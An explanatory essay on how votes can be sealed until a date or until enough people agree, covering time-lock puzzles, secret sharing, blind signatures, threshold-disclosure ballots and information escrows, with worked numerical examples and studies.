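In *Time-lock encryption*, Gwern asks whether a message can be encrypted without a trusted party so that it can be decrypted only after a certain date. The best-known attempt is the time-lock puzzle. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) designed one that takes a computer a long time to solve and whose solution is the key to an encrypted message.

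They first explained why a short key would not work. Suppose the founders encrypted the votes with a key so short that one computer could find it in ten years by trying every possibility. A leader with 1,000 computers could divide the possibilities among them and finish in under four days. For the puzzle, they chose repeated squaring, which cannot be divided among computers because each step starts from the result of the one before.

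The person who makes the puzzle follows these steps:

1. She multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n.
2. She decides how many squarings, t, the solver must do. If a computer can do S squarings a second and the seal should last T seconds, then t = T × S.
3. She picks a starting number, a, and works out b, the result of squaring it t times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. In symbols, b = a^(2^t) mod n.
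4. She encrypts the votes with a key K, publishes K + b (mod n) together with n, a, t and the encrypted votes, and destroys p and q.

With p = 11 and q = 23, n is 253. Starting from 2, squaring ten times modulo n gives 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, so b is 71. If the key is 100, she publishes 171. A solver who does all ten squarings can subtract 71 from 171 to get the key.

She does not have to do the squarings herself, because she knows p and q. She calculates (p − 1)(q − 1) = 220, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 220 and keeps the remainder, 144. She then calculates 2¹⁴⁴ mod 253, which is also 71. This saves no work in such a small example, but when t is in the trillions it replaces years of squaring with a few thousand multiplications. Anyone who could factor n could use the same shortcut.

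Rivest and colleagues point out that a computer must work on a ten-year puzzle for ten years to solve it, so if nobody starts until year five, the answer will come around year fifteen. They thought the method was best suited to puzzles that take less than a month.

In 1999, Rivest created a much longer time-lock puzzle, LCS35, to go with a time capsule for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The capsule held about 50 items from the history of computing and was to stay shut for 35 years unless someone solved the puzzle first, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it 15 years early, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

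Fabrot did roughly 80 trillion squarings in about three and a half years, or some 720,000 a second, on one core of an ordinary PC's processor. A second team finished soon after him. In a talk that year, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest mentioned a third solver who was almost done. Rivest has since set a new puzzle that he expects to take at least another 15 years.

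If a ten-year seal failed by the same proportion, the institute's votes would open before the end of year six. A more serious problem is that a colleague who hopes to dominate the institute could read the votes first. LCS35 lasted 20 years partly because nobody who could solve it quickly had started sooner, but this colleague would have every reason to start on the first day, buy the fastest processor available and keep the answer secret. The others would have to run their own machine for years just to learn what that colleague already knew. The puzzle also cannot be set to open after an event, such as a leader's refusal to step down, because only computation can open it.

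### Splitting a key among several holders

The other option is to encrypt the votes with an ordinary strong key and give the key to people or machines that will release it at the trigger. George's app works this way with a single holder. It encrypts each claim with a key managed by a cloud service, then publishes the claim automatically on the chosen date. George acknowledges that he alone has the access to decrypt claims early. Users must trust that he won't, and that the app will still be running on the chosen date.

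Key sharing reduces this dependence on one person. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a method for splitting a secret into shares so that recovering it requires at least a set number of them, called the threshold.

Suppose that the secret key is 7 and the founders want any two of three holders to be able to recover it. They pick a random number, 3, and form the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are points on the line:

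| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13, remainder 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16, remainder 5 | 5 |

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. Holders 1 and 2 see the value go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives 7, the secret. Holders 1 and 3 see a change of −5 over two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, so each step is again 3 and the secret is again 7.

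Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from their share alone. A share of 10 fits a secret of 7 with a step of 3, a secret of 0 with a step of 10, and each of the other nine possible secrets with some other step. No amount of computing power helps to choose between them. To require three holders, the founders would use a curve with an x² term instead of a line. A threshold of k holders needs a polynomial of degree k − 1.

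Rivest and colleagues adapted this idea to timed release. In one version, each holder publishes a list of encryption keys in advance, one for every future date, and releases each matching decryption key on its date. Voters encrypt the shares themselves, so the holders need not store any votes or know that the vote took place. At 200 bytes per key, a list covering every day for 50 years takes up about 3.6 megabytes.

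They also noted that until the keys are released, an observer cannot check that an encrypted message contains anything meaningful. A colleague who dislikes the limit could seal a string of nonsense, and the others would not find out for ten years. The rules therefore have to state in advance how to count an unreadable vote.

### How many holders should have to cooperate

A high threshold makes it hard for dishonest holders to open the votes early, but it also makes it more likely that too few holders will be left to open them on time. Suppose the institute appoints ten holders for ten years. Each has a 30 per cent chance of becoming unavailable by dying, losing their share or losing interest, and a separate 30 per cent chance of being corrupt enough to help open the votes early. If each holder's outcome is independent of the others', the results are as follows.

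| Holders who must cooperate, out of ten | Chance that enough remain to open the votes | Chance that enough are corrupt to open them early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 62% |
| 5 | 95% | 15% |
| 6 | 85% | 5% |
| 7 | 65% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | Less than 0.001% |

No row is clearly best. A threshold of seven almost rules out early opening but leaves about one chance in three that the votes will never be opened. A threshold of five nearly guarantees that they will be opened but carries a 15 per cent risk that someone reads them while supporting the limit is still dangerous. The founders have to decide which failure would be worse. If the votes carry names, people could lose their jobs after an early opening, which favours a higher threshold. If the votes are anonymous, losing the result may be worse.

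The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study these problems, used the online voting system Helios to fill seven posts in its 2025 election. Each of the three members of its election committee held a share of the key (IACR, 2025). The association chose the strictest threshold, which required all three shares to decrypt the tally. One member lost his "irretrievably", according to the announcement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It could not decrypt the tally and had to hold the election again.

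For the rerun, the association lowered the threshold to two of three trustees. Readers of Schneier's (2025) *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* pointed out that the original rule existed to stop two trustees from colluding, and one proposed three of five. With the 30 per cent risks from the table, requiring all three trustees gives a 34 per cent chance of opening the votes and a 3 per cent chance of early collusion. Two of three gives 78 and 22 per cent, and three of five gives 84 and 16 per cent, so on these assumptions three of five is better than two of three on both measures.

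The institute's key shares would have to survive for ten years, compared with about a month for the association's, and the people holding them would probably be less careful with keys than professional cryptographers. A commenter on Schneier's post quoted Ben Adida, who created Helios, as saying that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

### A ruler who can reach every holder

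Adding more holders would seem to solve the problem. If all 100 colleagues hold shares and any 50 can open the votes, the same 30 per cent risks give about a 1 in 45,000 chance of early collusion and an even smaller chance that too few holders remain to open them.

These figures assume that the holders act independently, which is the assumption a dominant colleague is most likely to break. Holders lose their keys for unrelated reasons, but a leader who controls everyone's salary can put pressure on all of them at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the leader can make every holder obey. The risk of early opening is then at least 10 per cent, whatever the threshold or the number of holders. With ten holders and a threshold of seven, the risk rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the leader wants to suppress the votes instead, the chance of opening them falls from 65 per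 cent to about 58 per cent.

The leader does not need every holder to refuse. If opening the votes takes seven of the ten holders, four can keep them shut for good by refusing. If it takes only five, six must refuse.

So the holders' circumstances matter more than their number. Ten holders in ten organisations and several countries, none of whom depends on the institute for money, are safer than 100 of its own employees. Korinsky (2020), in *Electt*, suggests a way to use such differences, with an election system that encrypts each ballot in three layers. The candidates hold the keys to one layer, independent observers hold the keys to another, and the computers that run the election hold the keys to the last. A majority of each group must release its keys to decrypt the ballot.

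At the institute, one group of ten might be colleagues and another ten outsiders, with six from each needed to open the votes. Under the original risks, still assumed independent, the votes would have a 72 per cent chance of opening and a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking early. A leader who controlled all the colleagues could not read the votes without the outsiders, but could stop them from being opened, because each group has a veto. Layers therefore suit founders who worry more about votes leaking early than about votes never being opened.

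### What blockchain systems have achieved

Li and colleagues built the most thoroughly tested version of a key-holder system. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and extend, so no single owner can delete or rewrite an entry. A program on the ledger, called a smart contract, stores the encrypted messages, keeps the holders' deposits, and pays the holders when they release their shares on time. If a holder submits a share too early, the contract removes the holder from the list and keeps the deposit.

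The voter can give every holder a different share by publishing one short message. Each holder has its own secret number s and publishes gˢ, where g is a fixed public starting value. The voter picks a random number r and publishes gʳ. The voter then raises gˢ to the power r, the holder raises gʳ to the power s, and both get gʳˢ, which is the holder's share. Outsiders see gˢ and gʳ but cannot work out r or s from them, because that would mean solving the "discrete logarithm problem", for which no fast method is known on ordinary computers.

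The same values let anyone test whether a share that a holder releases is genuine. In earlier systems, the sender supplied the check values, so a malicious sender could supply false ones and make honest holders lose their deposits. Li et al. prove that this cannot happen in their design.

They tested it with servers in the United States, Britain, northern Europe and Australia, and processed over 1,000 transactions. With ten holders, messages missed their chosen opening time by 18 to 30 seconds, whether the seal lasted ten minutes or a week. For comparison, they used Bitcoin, which they considered the steadiest large puzzle because its network adjusts the difficulty so that each puzzle takes ten minutes. A week-long seal timed by Bitcoin missed by more than two hours on average. Raising the number of holders to 40 did not slow the release of shares, but the time each holder needed to check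 them grew in proportion to the number of holders.

A ten-year vote does not need the to-the-second accuracy that an auction does. Bitcoin's puzzles took 9.8 minutes on average, instead of the intended ten, in the year that Li and colleagues examined. At that rate a ten-year seal would open about ten weeks early, which the institute could tolerate. But the institute does need to know whether the holders will still be there after ten years, and a test that lasted a week cannot show that.

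The security results are also limited because Li and colleagues did not invite anyone to attack the running system or bribe its holders. They did prove mathematically, and partly checked with a program called the Tamarin Prover, that outsiders and any group of holders smaller than the threshold cannot open a message early. They also calculated that an attacker who tampered with the clock of the Ethereum blockchain could gain at most 15 seconds, with a chance of less than 0.0001 per cent.

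They simulated elections with real ballots to show why early access matters. In a British Labour leadership vote with 266 voters, 40 people who knew how the others had voted could change the winner. Colleagues who all vote on the same founding day have little use for such knowledge. At the institute, the danger of opening votes early is reprisals years later, and the contract protects only weakly against them. It can penalize a holder who submits a share to the blockchain too early, but not one who gives it privately to the leader and then submits it again on the proper day.

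Voters could hold the shares themselves. *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) tested this with 40 people, 30 of whom volunteered. Participants named rewards as the strongest reason to take part, and deposits discouraged them. But in a statistical model of their choices, a sense of goodwill predicted volunteering better than money did. Participants were less willing to hold shares for controversial or political votes, so a vote on limiting someone's power might attract fewer volunteers.

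The system is cheap to run. A transaction on a low-cost blockchain cost about $0.006 in June 2025, and the system needs one for each ballot and one more for each holder who releases a key, so a vote among 100 colleagues who all held keys would cost roughly $1.20. Storage is the weak point, because the test system kept each volunteer's secret key in a web browser. That is adequate for an election that lasts a few days, but over ten years most people will replace their laptops and could lose their keys.

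### Admitting each voter once without recording names

The institute has to make sure that only the 100 colleagues vote, and only once each. Checking names is the easy way to do this, but it could create a list linking names to votes, which a future leader would want to find.

*Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* describes a voting system that uses secret identifiers. The organiser checks who is eligible, gives each voter a different identifier and publishes a scrambled version of the whole set. Voters include their identifiers in their encrypted ballots, and once the ballots are opened, anyone can check the identifiers against the published set. But an organiser who kept a record of who received which identifier could match every ballot to a name, and voters have no way to check whether such a record exists. Participants' average confidence in their anonymity still rose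 from 0.57 to 0.72, on a scale of 0 to 1, after they used the system.

Blind signatures remove the need to trust the organiser with the link between voters and their votes. Korinsky describes them as a way for an official to sign something they cannot see. It is as if the voter put a slip of paper inside an envelope lined with carbon paper, and the official signed the outside, copying the signature onto the slip.

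The usual method relies on arithmetic with remainders. Suppose that the registrar's public numbers are 33 and 3, and her private number is 7:

1. A colleague picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. She multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the registrar the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7.
2. The registrar checks that the colleague is on the list and has not already had a signature. She raises 7 to the power of her private number, which leaves a remainder of 28, and sends that back.
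3. The colleague divides 28 by her blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. She attaches 5 and 14 to her sealed vote. Anyone can confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, so the registrar must have signed the token, and can reject a second vote that carries the same one.

The registrar has seen 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14. Any other usable token could also have produced 7 with a different blinding number, so her records do not help her tell whose token is whose. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits and an extra step that prevents people from combining old signatures into new ones.

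A dishonest registrar could still sign tokens for voters who do not exist. The institute can guard against this by publishing the names of everyone who received a signature and comparing the number of names with the number of votes. If 100 people received signatures and 100 votes appear, the registrar cannot have added any votes unless somebody abstained.

Korinsky warns that researchers have found faults in blind-signature systems that could compromise a whole election. He also describes an alternative, the "linkable ring signature", which needs no registrar. One of the 100 colleagues signs on behalf of the group, and observers can tell that a member signed but not which one. If someone signs twice, observers can tell that both signatures came from the same person.

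None of this helps if the colleague sends her vote from her office computer and the server records the address. A mix network is designed to prevent anyone from tracing the vote to that address. Korinsky traces the idea to a 1981 proposal by the cryptographer David Chaum. The voter wraps her vote in several layers of encryption, one for each server in a chain. Each server in turn collects a batch of votes, removes its layer from each, shuffles them and passes them on. An observer who watches both ends of the chain cannot match outgoing votes to incoming ones, as long as at least one server keeps its shuffle secret. The batch has to be large, so all 100 colleagues should vote before the first server passes anything on.

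Some voting systems leave the names attached and protect the votes with "homomorphic" encryption, which lets officials add up encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. This suits founders who want to publish only a total, but if enough key holders collude, they can also decrypt each vote and see whose it is. With blind signatures, even if all the key holders colluded, they would find only 100 anonymous votes. Blind signatures are therefore safer when the seal has to survive a powerful leader, although they rule out ever revealing how that leader voted. Neither method fully protects voters from coercion, because a voter who keeps her token or random string may be able to prove how she voted.

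### Keeping the seal intact for decades

The leader may find it simpler to destroy the votes than to read them. If the only copy is on the institute's server, the leader can order the IT department to delete it. Storing the votes on a blockchain prevents this. So does giving every colleague a copy of all 100 encrypted votes and printing a hash of the complete file in a newspaper, so that anyone can prove their copy is genuine.

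Once the votes are widely copied, however, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who breaks the encryption before the trigger can read the votes, and the founders cannot restore secrecy by encrypting them again. The risk is small over a month, but over ten years or more, quantum computers or new mathematics could break the encryption.

A large quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms and factor large numbers quickly. In April 2026 Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells protection against attacks by quantum computers, awarded a prize to a researcher who had used one to break a 15-bit key of the type that blockchains use. An ordinary computer could try all 32,767 possible values of that key in a moment, and the keys in use have 256 bits. But the company also reported that estimates of the number of physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break a 256-bit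 key had fallen to under 500,000, and in one paper to as few as 10,000.

New mathematics could break a seal sooner, because it might need no new hardware. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) found no announcement or published result supporting the rumours, and described an independent group of 21 cryptographers formed to advise on how to disclose such a break. AI has already found weaknesses in newer designs. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a stronger attack on HAWK, a signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers later withdrew it. Choosing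 a post-quantum scheme today therefore does not guarantee that a seal will stay secure for decades.

The parts of a sealed vote do not all face the same danger.

| Part | What its secrecy depends on | What a large quantum computer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment with a random string | The difficulty of guessing the string | Very little if the string is long |
| Time-lock puzzle | The difficulty of factoring | Open the votes at once |
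| Li and colleagues' system | The difficulty of discrete logarithms | Open the votes at once, without the holders |
| Shamir shares delivered by hand | Too few holders colluding | Nothing |
| Blind signature of the kind shown above | The random blinding number | Forge new tokens, but not link old ones to names |
| Mix network | The encryption of each layer, usually of a type that quantum computers threaten | Link voters to votes, if someone recorded the traffic |

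The last row is a particular concern for anonymous votes. A leader who recorded the network traffic on the founding day could decrypt it years later and learn who cast each vote, even if the votes had already opened properly as an anonymous list. Colleagues who drop their sealed votes into a physical box leave no such record.

The founders could avoid most of the vulnerable parts by using older methods. They would encrypt the votes with an ordinary cipher and a long random key, then give the holders shares of the key on paper. Known quantum attacks are far weaker against this kind of encryption. To keep codebreakers from getting the encrypted votes, the founders could also publish only a hash of the file and leave the file with the holders, but the leader would then have fewer copies to find and destroy.

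## Opening votes once enough people agree

A sealed vote needs a rule for when it opens. One option is to open the votes only if enough people have voted the same way. This suits a limit that many people want but nobody wants to be the first to support.

### Why people who want change stay silent

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people express a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone, including their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring, his exiled opponent Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would probably stay in power. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would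 take him when his French visa ran out.

In Kuran's model, people choosing a side in public consider their reputation, because each side rewards its supporters and the rewards grow with the side's share of support. They also consider their integrity, because they dislike professing what they do not believe. They ignore the benefits of a change of government, since one person's stance has almost no effect on whether it happens.

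Suppose that a member of an assembly privately wants its leader removed, and that a share S of the assembly openly agrees. Joining the opposition brings her 10S units of goodwill, backing the leader brings 10(1 − S), and hiding her real view costs her 4 units of self-respect. She speaks out if

10S + 4 > 10(1 − S), that is, if S > 0.3.

A colleague who would lose 8 units by hiding his view will speak once 10 per cent of the assembly has spoken, and one who would lose 2 units will speak once 40 per cent has. As long as all three expect almost nobody to speak, they stay quiet, and the leader appears to have everyone's support.

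The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already built models around such cut-offs, which he called thresholds. One example in Granovetter (1978) is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Small differences in thresholds can change the outcome. Suppose 60 members want the leader gone, and each will speak out only after seeing a certain number of others do so. The first member needs to see none, the second needs to see one, and so on up to 59, so eventually all 60 speak out. If the second member needs to see two others instead of one, only the first speaks out, and the leader has just one person to punish.

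Kuran's historical cases fit this account, but they do not measure how many people were hiding their views, and intelligence agencies can misjudge a country for other reasons.

### An assembly of 100

Suppose the assembly has 100 members and 60 of them want to remove the leader. It holds a sealed vote, and the votes open, with names, only if at least 51 members vote yes. If they open, the leader is out of office.

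If all 60 vote yes, their names appear at the same moment, so the leader can't target the first few before the rest come forward. A supporter's name appears only if at least 50 others also voted yes. In the earlier calculation, that makes open opposition worth at least 5.1 units of goodwill and loyalty at most 4.9, so even a member who doesn't mind hiding her view does better in the opposition. If fewer than 51 vote yes, nobody sees her name and she looks as loyal as before.

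The 60 still have to trust the seal, because the vote fails if ten of them stay away or vote no out of caution. If each has a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of the others, the chance of reaching 51 is about 93 per cent. If each person's chance drops to 80 per cent, the chance of reaching 51 falls to about 21 per cent. When the trigger is close to the real level of support, small doubts about secrecy can therefore greatly reduce the chance of reaching it.

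Suppose 15 of the 60 get scared and back out, so the count stops at 45. What the leader can learn depends on what the rules make public.

| What the assembly publishes after a failed vote | What the leader can learn |
|---|---|
| A running total, updated as people vote | 45 members voted yes, and when each of those votes came in |
| The final total | 45 members voted yes |
| Only that the vote failed | No more than 50 members voted yes |
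| Nothing | Nothing, unless a member talks |

Publishing the total helps whichever side can act on it sooner. If the leader is sure of 30 loyal members, the 45 yes votes must have come from the other 70. Each of those 70 then has a 64 per cent chance of being an opponent, and may lose a committee seat because of it. But the 15 who lost their nerve also learn that they could have won, and may vote yes next time.

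A successful vote also creates risks, because publishing the 60 names makes it easy to identify the other 40 members as people who did not support removal. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives to bring them to power, partly because the new leaders remember how quickly their predecessor's support collapsed.

### Templeton's semi-secret ballot

Templeton worked out two ways to run such a vote. In *Wanted*, he suggested splitting the key to each member's identity among all the other members, but admitted that the method was messy and might need new keys for every question. He left open whether the names should stay secret permanently after a failed vote, or only until the member left office or died.

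*Semi-Secret Ballot could be good for impeachment votes* returns to the idea of votes that nobody can decrypt until a majority has said yes. Its example is the legalisation of marijuana, which it says most legislators privately supported. The measure would become law at the moment its supporters' names were revealed, so they would never be exposed as a minority.

That post also describes a version that needs no cryptography:

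1. Each member receives a sealed envelope with their name inside.
2. The member marks yes or no on the outside, hides the mark by folding the envelope or putting it in a plain outer one, and drops it into a ballot box.
3. Officials open the box in front of everyone and count the marks.
4. If yes wins, they open the envelopes and read out how each member voted.
5. If no wins, they burn or shred the envelopes, still sealed, in front of everyone.

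The paper version is easy to understand and leaves no encrypted file that someone could break later. But everyone in the room sees the total, so a failed vote of 45 would give the leader the information in the second row of the table. Whoever prepares the envelopes could also secretly mark them. The paper version also cannot keep a vote sealed for ten years, because the count happens immediately.

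Templeton wrote the post in 2021, during the second impeachment of Donald Trump. Conviction needed 17 Republican senators to join the Democrats, and he thought many Republicans feared Trump, their party, its donors and Fox News. He suggested that the Republicans first hold a semi-secret ballot among themselves. If at least 26 of them, a majority, wanted to convict, the party would expect all its senators to do so, though it could not force them. Otherwise, it would expect them all to acquit.

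A commenter doubted that this would change anything, arguing that Trump's 74 million voters would still be there after a conviction, could find another figurehead, and would take revenge on the senators who had defied him. Templeton replied that only a secret vote or poll could show how many senators would convict in private. The commenter's point applies to any rule that opens votes once enough people agree, because being in the majority inside the chamber gives members little protection from people outside it.

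### A trigger for each voter

The assembly and Templeton's ballots use one trigger for everybody. In *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) let each voter choose her own. After voting, she sets a threshold between 0 and 100 per cent. Her vote appears beside her name only if the share of votes for her option reaches that threshold, and a threshold of 100 per cent keeps it secret whatever the result. The vote counts either way, because the threshold affects only who can see it.

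Their model has two options, one of which carries a social stigma. One of the options is actually the better one, and each voter has a private view that is more likely to be right than wrong. A voter's payoff has six parts:

u = βW + φH + κA − η f(μ) B − πN − cV

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| βW | The benefit if the group chooses the better option |
| φH | The satisfaction of voting in line with her own view |
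| κA | The value of being thought to have voted for the better option |
| η f(μ) B | The stigma of being thought to have voted for the controversial option |
| πN | The loss of privacy if her vote appears beside her name |
| cV | The effort of voting at all |

W, H, N and V are each 1 if the event they stand for happens and 0 if it does not, while A and B are the probabilities that observers assign after seeing the results. When a voter is uncertain about any of these, she uses its expected value. The controversial option's share of the vote is μ, and f(μ) is 1/μ, up to a maximum. The stigma is multiplied by 10 if 10 per cent support the option, and by about 1.7 if 60 per cent do.

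Everyone who finds voting easy votes honestly in an anonymous vote, but in a public one, people who value privacy stay away, and people who fear the stigma of supporting a controversial option switch to the safer one. If enough people fear the stigma, the group can choose the safer option even when the other is better. With thresholds, voters can set how many others must vote the same way before their own names are revealed. People who value privacy can then vote and stay hidden, while those who fear the stigma can set a high threshold. A large vote for the controversial option also suggests that it may be the better one, which gives its supporters another reason to be named. Braghieri and colleagues prove that, with thresholds, the same people vote the same way as in an anonymous ballot, and some supporters of each option are named.

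The proof depends on the strength of the stigma. If the stigma is too weak, public voting does no harm and thresholds are unnecessary. If it is too strong, people avoid the controversial option even when they can hide, because observers may still suspect them.

It also requires enough people to abstain for ordinary reasons such as illness, travel or lack of interest. The published list shows both abstainers and hidden voters as names with no vote beside them. If nobody ever abstained, a blank would suggest that the person had something to hide. When too few people abstain, Braghieri and colleagues suggest choosing some voters at random and keeping their votes anonymous, which adds blanks that don't depend on how the person voted.

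### The Berkeley experiment

The researchers tested the rule on 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, in October and November 2025. They had planned for more, but the campus laboratory could not recruit them. The students voted on whether the university should allow transgender women to compete in women's sports. About 80 per cent thought being in favour was more socially acceptable on campus, so the researchers treated a vote against as the controversial choice. They promised to pass the totals to the chancellor's office, where the results might influence university policy.

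The researchers randomly assigned students to an anonymous, public or threshold vote. Students in the threshold group first watched a video, did a practice round and answered questions until they got them right. They then set their thresholds by answering a series of questions about whether they would share their vote if a given percentage agreed with them. After the vote, each student received a spreadsheet listing everyone in their group. The anonymous group's spreadsheet showed no votes, the public group's showed every vote, and the threshold group's showed only the votes that had met their thresholds.

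| Result | Anonymous | Public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the group | 106 | 105 | 87 |
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against, out of all students | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Voted in favour, out of those who voted | 44.6% | 63.6% | 48.6% |
| Votes shown with names, out of all students | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |

Public voting raised abstention by about 70 per cent and reversed the result. The anonymous group rejected the proposal by 46 votes to 37, while the public group approved it by 42 to 24. The threshold group rejected it by 37 to 35, and its behaviour did not differ significantly from the anonymous group's.

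This is strong evidence that publicity changed how students voted, because they were randomly assigned to the voting rules. The evidence that thresholds fully restored honest voting is weaker. The share of votes against differed by only 0.9 percentage points between the threshold and anonymous groups, but with so few students the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

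Supporters of the controversial view were more cautious about being named. Half of them set a threshold of at least 75 per cent, while the median on the other side was 45 per cent. Names were disclosed for 11 of the 37 votes against and 18 of the 35 in favour. If the assembly's 60 opponents chose thresholds similar to the cautious side's, at most half of them would be named, even though they had won. A fixed trigger of 51 would name all 60, but some who wanted a higher threshold might refuse to take part.

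As the model requires, the abstainers made opponents harder to identify. In the threshold group, 58 students appeared without a vote, and 26 of them had voted against the proposal. An observer who picked one of the 58 at random would have a 45 per cent chance of picking an opponent, barely higher than the 42.5 per cent for the whole group. Without the 15 abstainers, the chance would have been 60 per cent.

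### When the audience is a ruler

Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one issue at one institution, with one set of stakes. The students risked their classmates' disapproval, but a leader fighting to stay in office can have people fired or arrested. Those penalties could easily exceed the moderate stigma that the model allows.

An opponent's risk of punishment may also fail to shrink as more people oppose the leader. If the leader can punish only 10 people, each of 10 opponents is certain to suffer, while each of 60 has a one-in-six chance, so numbers protect them much as they do in the model. But if the leader can dismiss all 60 by signing one order, being one of many doesn't help. They are then safe only if the leader is removed when the votes open, or at least loses the power to dismiss them.

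A ruler might also refuse to treat a blank entry as innocent. Classmates had little reason to act on a 45 per cent suspicion, but a ruler might dismiss all 58 students with blank entries, even though 32 of the dismissals would be mistakes. Members who foresaw this would set a low threshold and vote loyally, and the count would be as misleading as a public vote.

Finally, the students decided within minutes and received the results after data collection ended, whereas members of the assembly might have to trust the seal for ten years while the leader's power grew.

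### A conditional pledge for AI researchers

In May 2026, a forum post titled *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge for employees of the leading AI companies. Each would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The post's author suspected that many researchers were worried about the technology but felt powerless to change its course alone. The author was inspired by biologists who decided to halt their own work on "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

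The author would begin with a survey to find out what version, if any, researchers would accept. A secure website would then collect pledges under real names, check where each person worked, and keep the names confidential unless the trigger was met. Meanwhile, it would publish a total for each company, with labels such as "Org. A" replacing company names. The author thought these totals could put pressure on governments even if nobody walked out, because they would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

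Requiring N people at every company makes the walkout hard to trigger. The pledge's provisional list had seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of producing enough pledges, all seven would do so only 21 per cent of the time. One reluctant company could block the walkout even if the other six had enough pledges. Dropping that company would make the pledge easier to trigger, but its researchers could keep working while their competitors stopped.

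The author lists several practical obstacles:

- Pledgers would have to prove where they worked without alerting their employers, and the author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address.
- Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay.
- Foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed.
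- Researchers at Chinese companies might attract government scrutiny and face consequences beyond losing their jobs.
- Some researchers might doubt that a pause would achieve anything.

The survey would also need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner to run it.

A commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it little. He also estimated that the companies he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, and he concluded that a year-long pause could not work without staff from xAI. The author replied that companies were still thought to need their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major impact.

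The proposal would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed, and they would be expected to if they changed employer. This is sensible for a promise that depends on where someone works, but it makes the pledge less firm than a sealed vote. Researchers who saw the total approaching N could withdraw just before they had to walk out, and anyone who had signed only to look brave or to encourage others would have a strong reason to.

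### Escrows for reports of abuse

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) applies the same idea to complaints. Its main example is a student whose professor has harassed her. She may stay silent because a lone accuser faces disbelief and retaliation, even though she would gladly support someone else's complaint. An "allegation escrow" lets her leave her complaint with a trusted third party, who passes it to the authorities only if another person accuses the same professor.

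Ayres and Unkovic point out that a student who files a complaint does not know whether hers is the first or the one that opens the others. This protects her and makes the complaints more believable. If several students independently describe the same behaviour, investigators have less reason to suspect that one copied another. Sealed votes have the same advantage, because a member who votes to remove a leader without knowing how others have voted cannot be copying them.

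The escrow also has a drawback, since some people who would have complained openly will use it instead, and their complaints will stay sealed if no second accuser comes forward. Ayres and Unkovic simulated both effects. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would complain openly without an escrow, and that 5 per cent of those would switch to one if it existed. They also assumed that 15 per cent of otherwise silent victims would use the escrow, and that two complaints would open it.

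| Students harassed by one professor | Chance of investigation without the escrow | Chance with the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

The escrow raises the average chance of an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent, although about three-quarters of the complaints placed in it are never released. If 70 per cent of victims would complain openly anyway, the escrow slightly lowers the average chance, from 94.6 to 93.8 per cent. These figures show how the effects interact but do not predict real behaviour, because Ayres and Unkovic chose the assumptions after informally asking professors and students.

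Raising the trigger from two complaints to three leaves 97 per cent of the escrowed complaints unopened and makes an investigation slightly less likely than if there were no escrow. A higher trigger might persuade more victims to use the escrow, but the share of silent victims who did so would have to rise from 15 to about 36 per cent to make up the difference. This is discouraging for the assembly, because a second complaint can start an investigation but removing a leader takes 51 votes.

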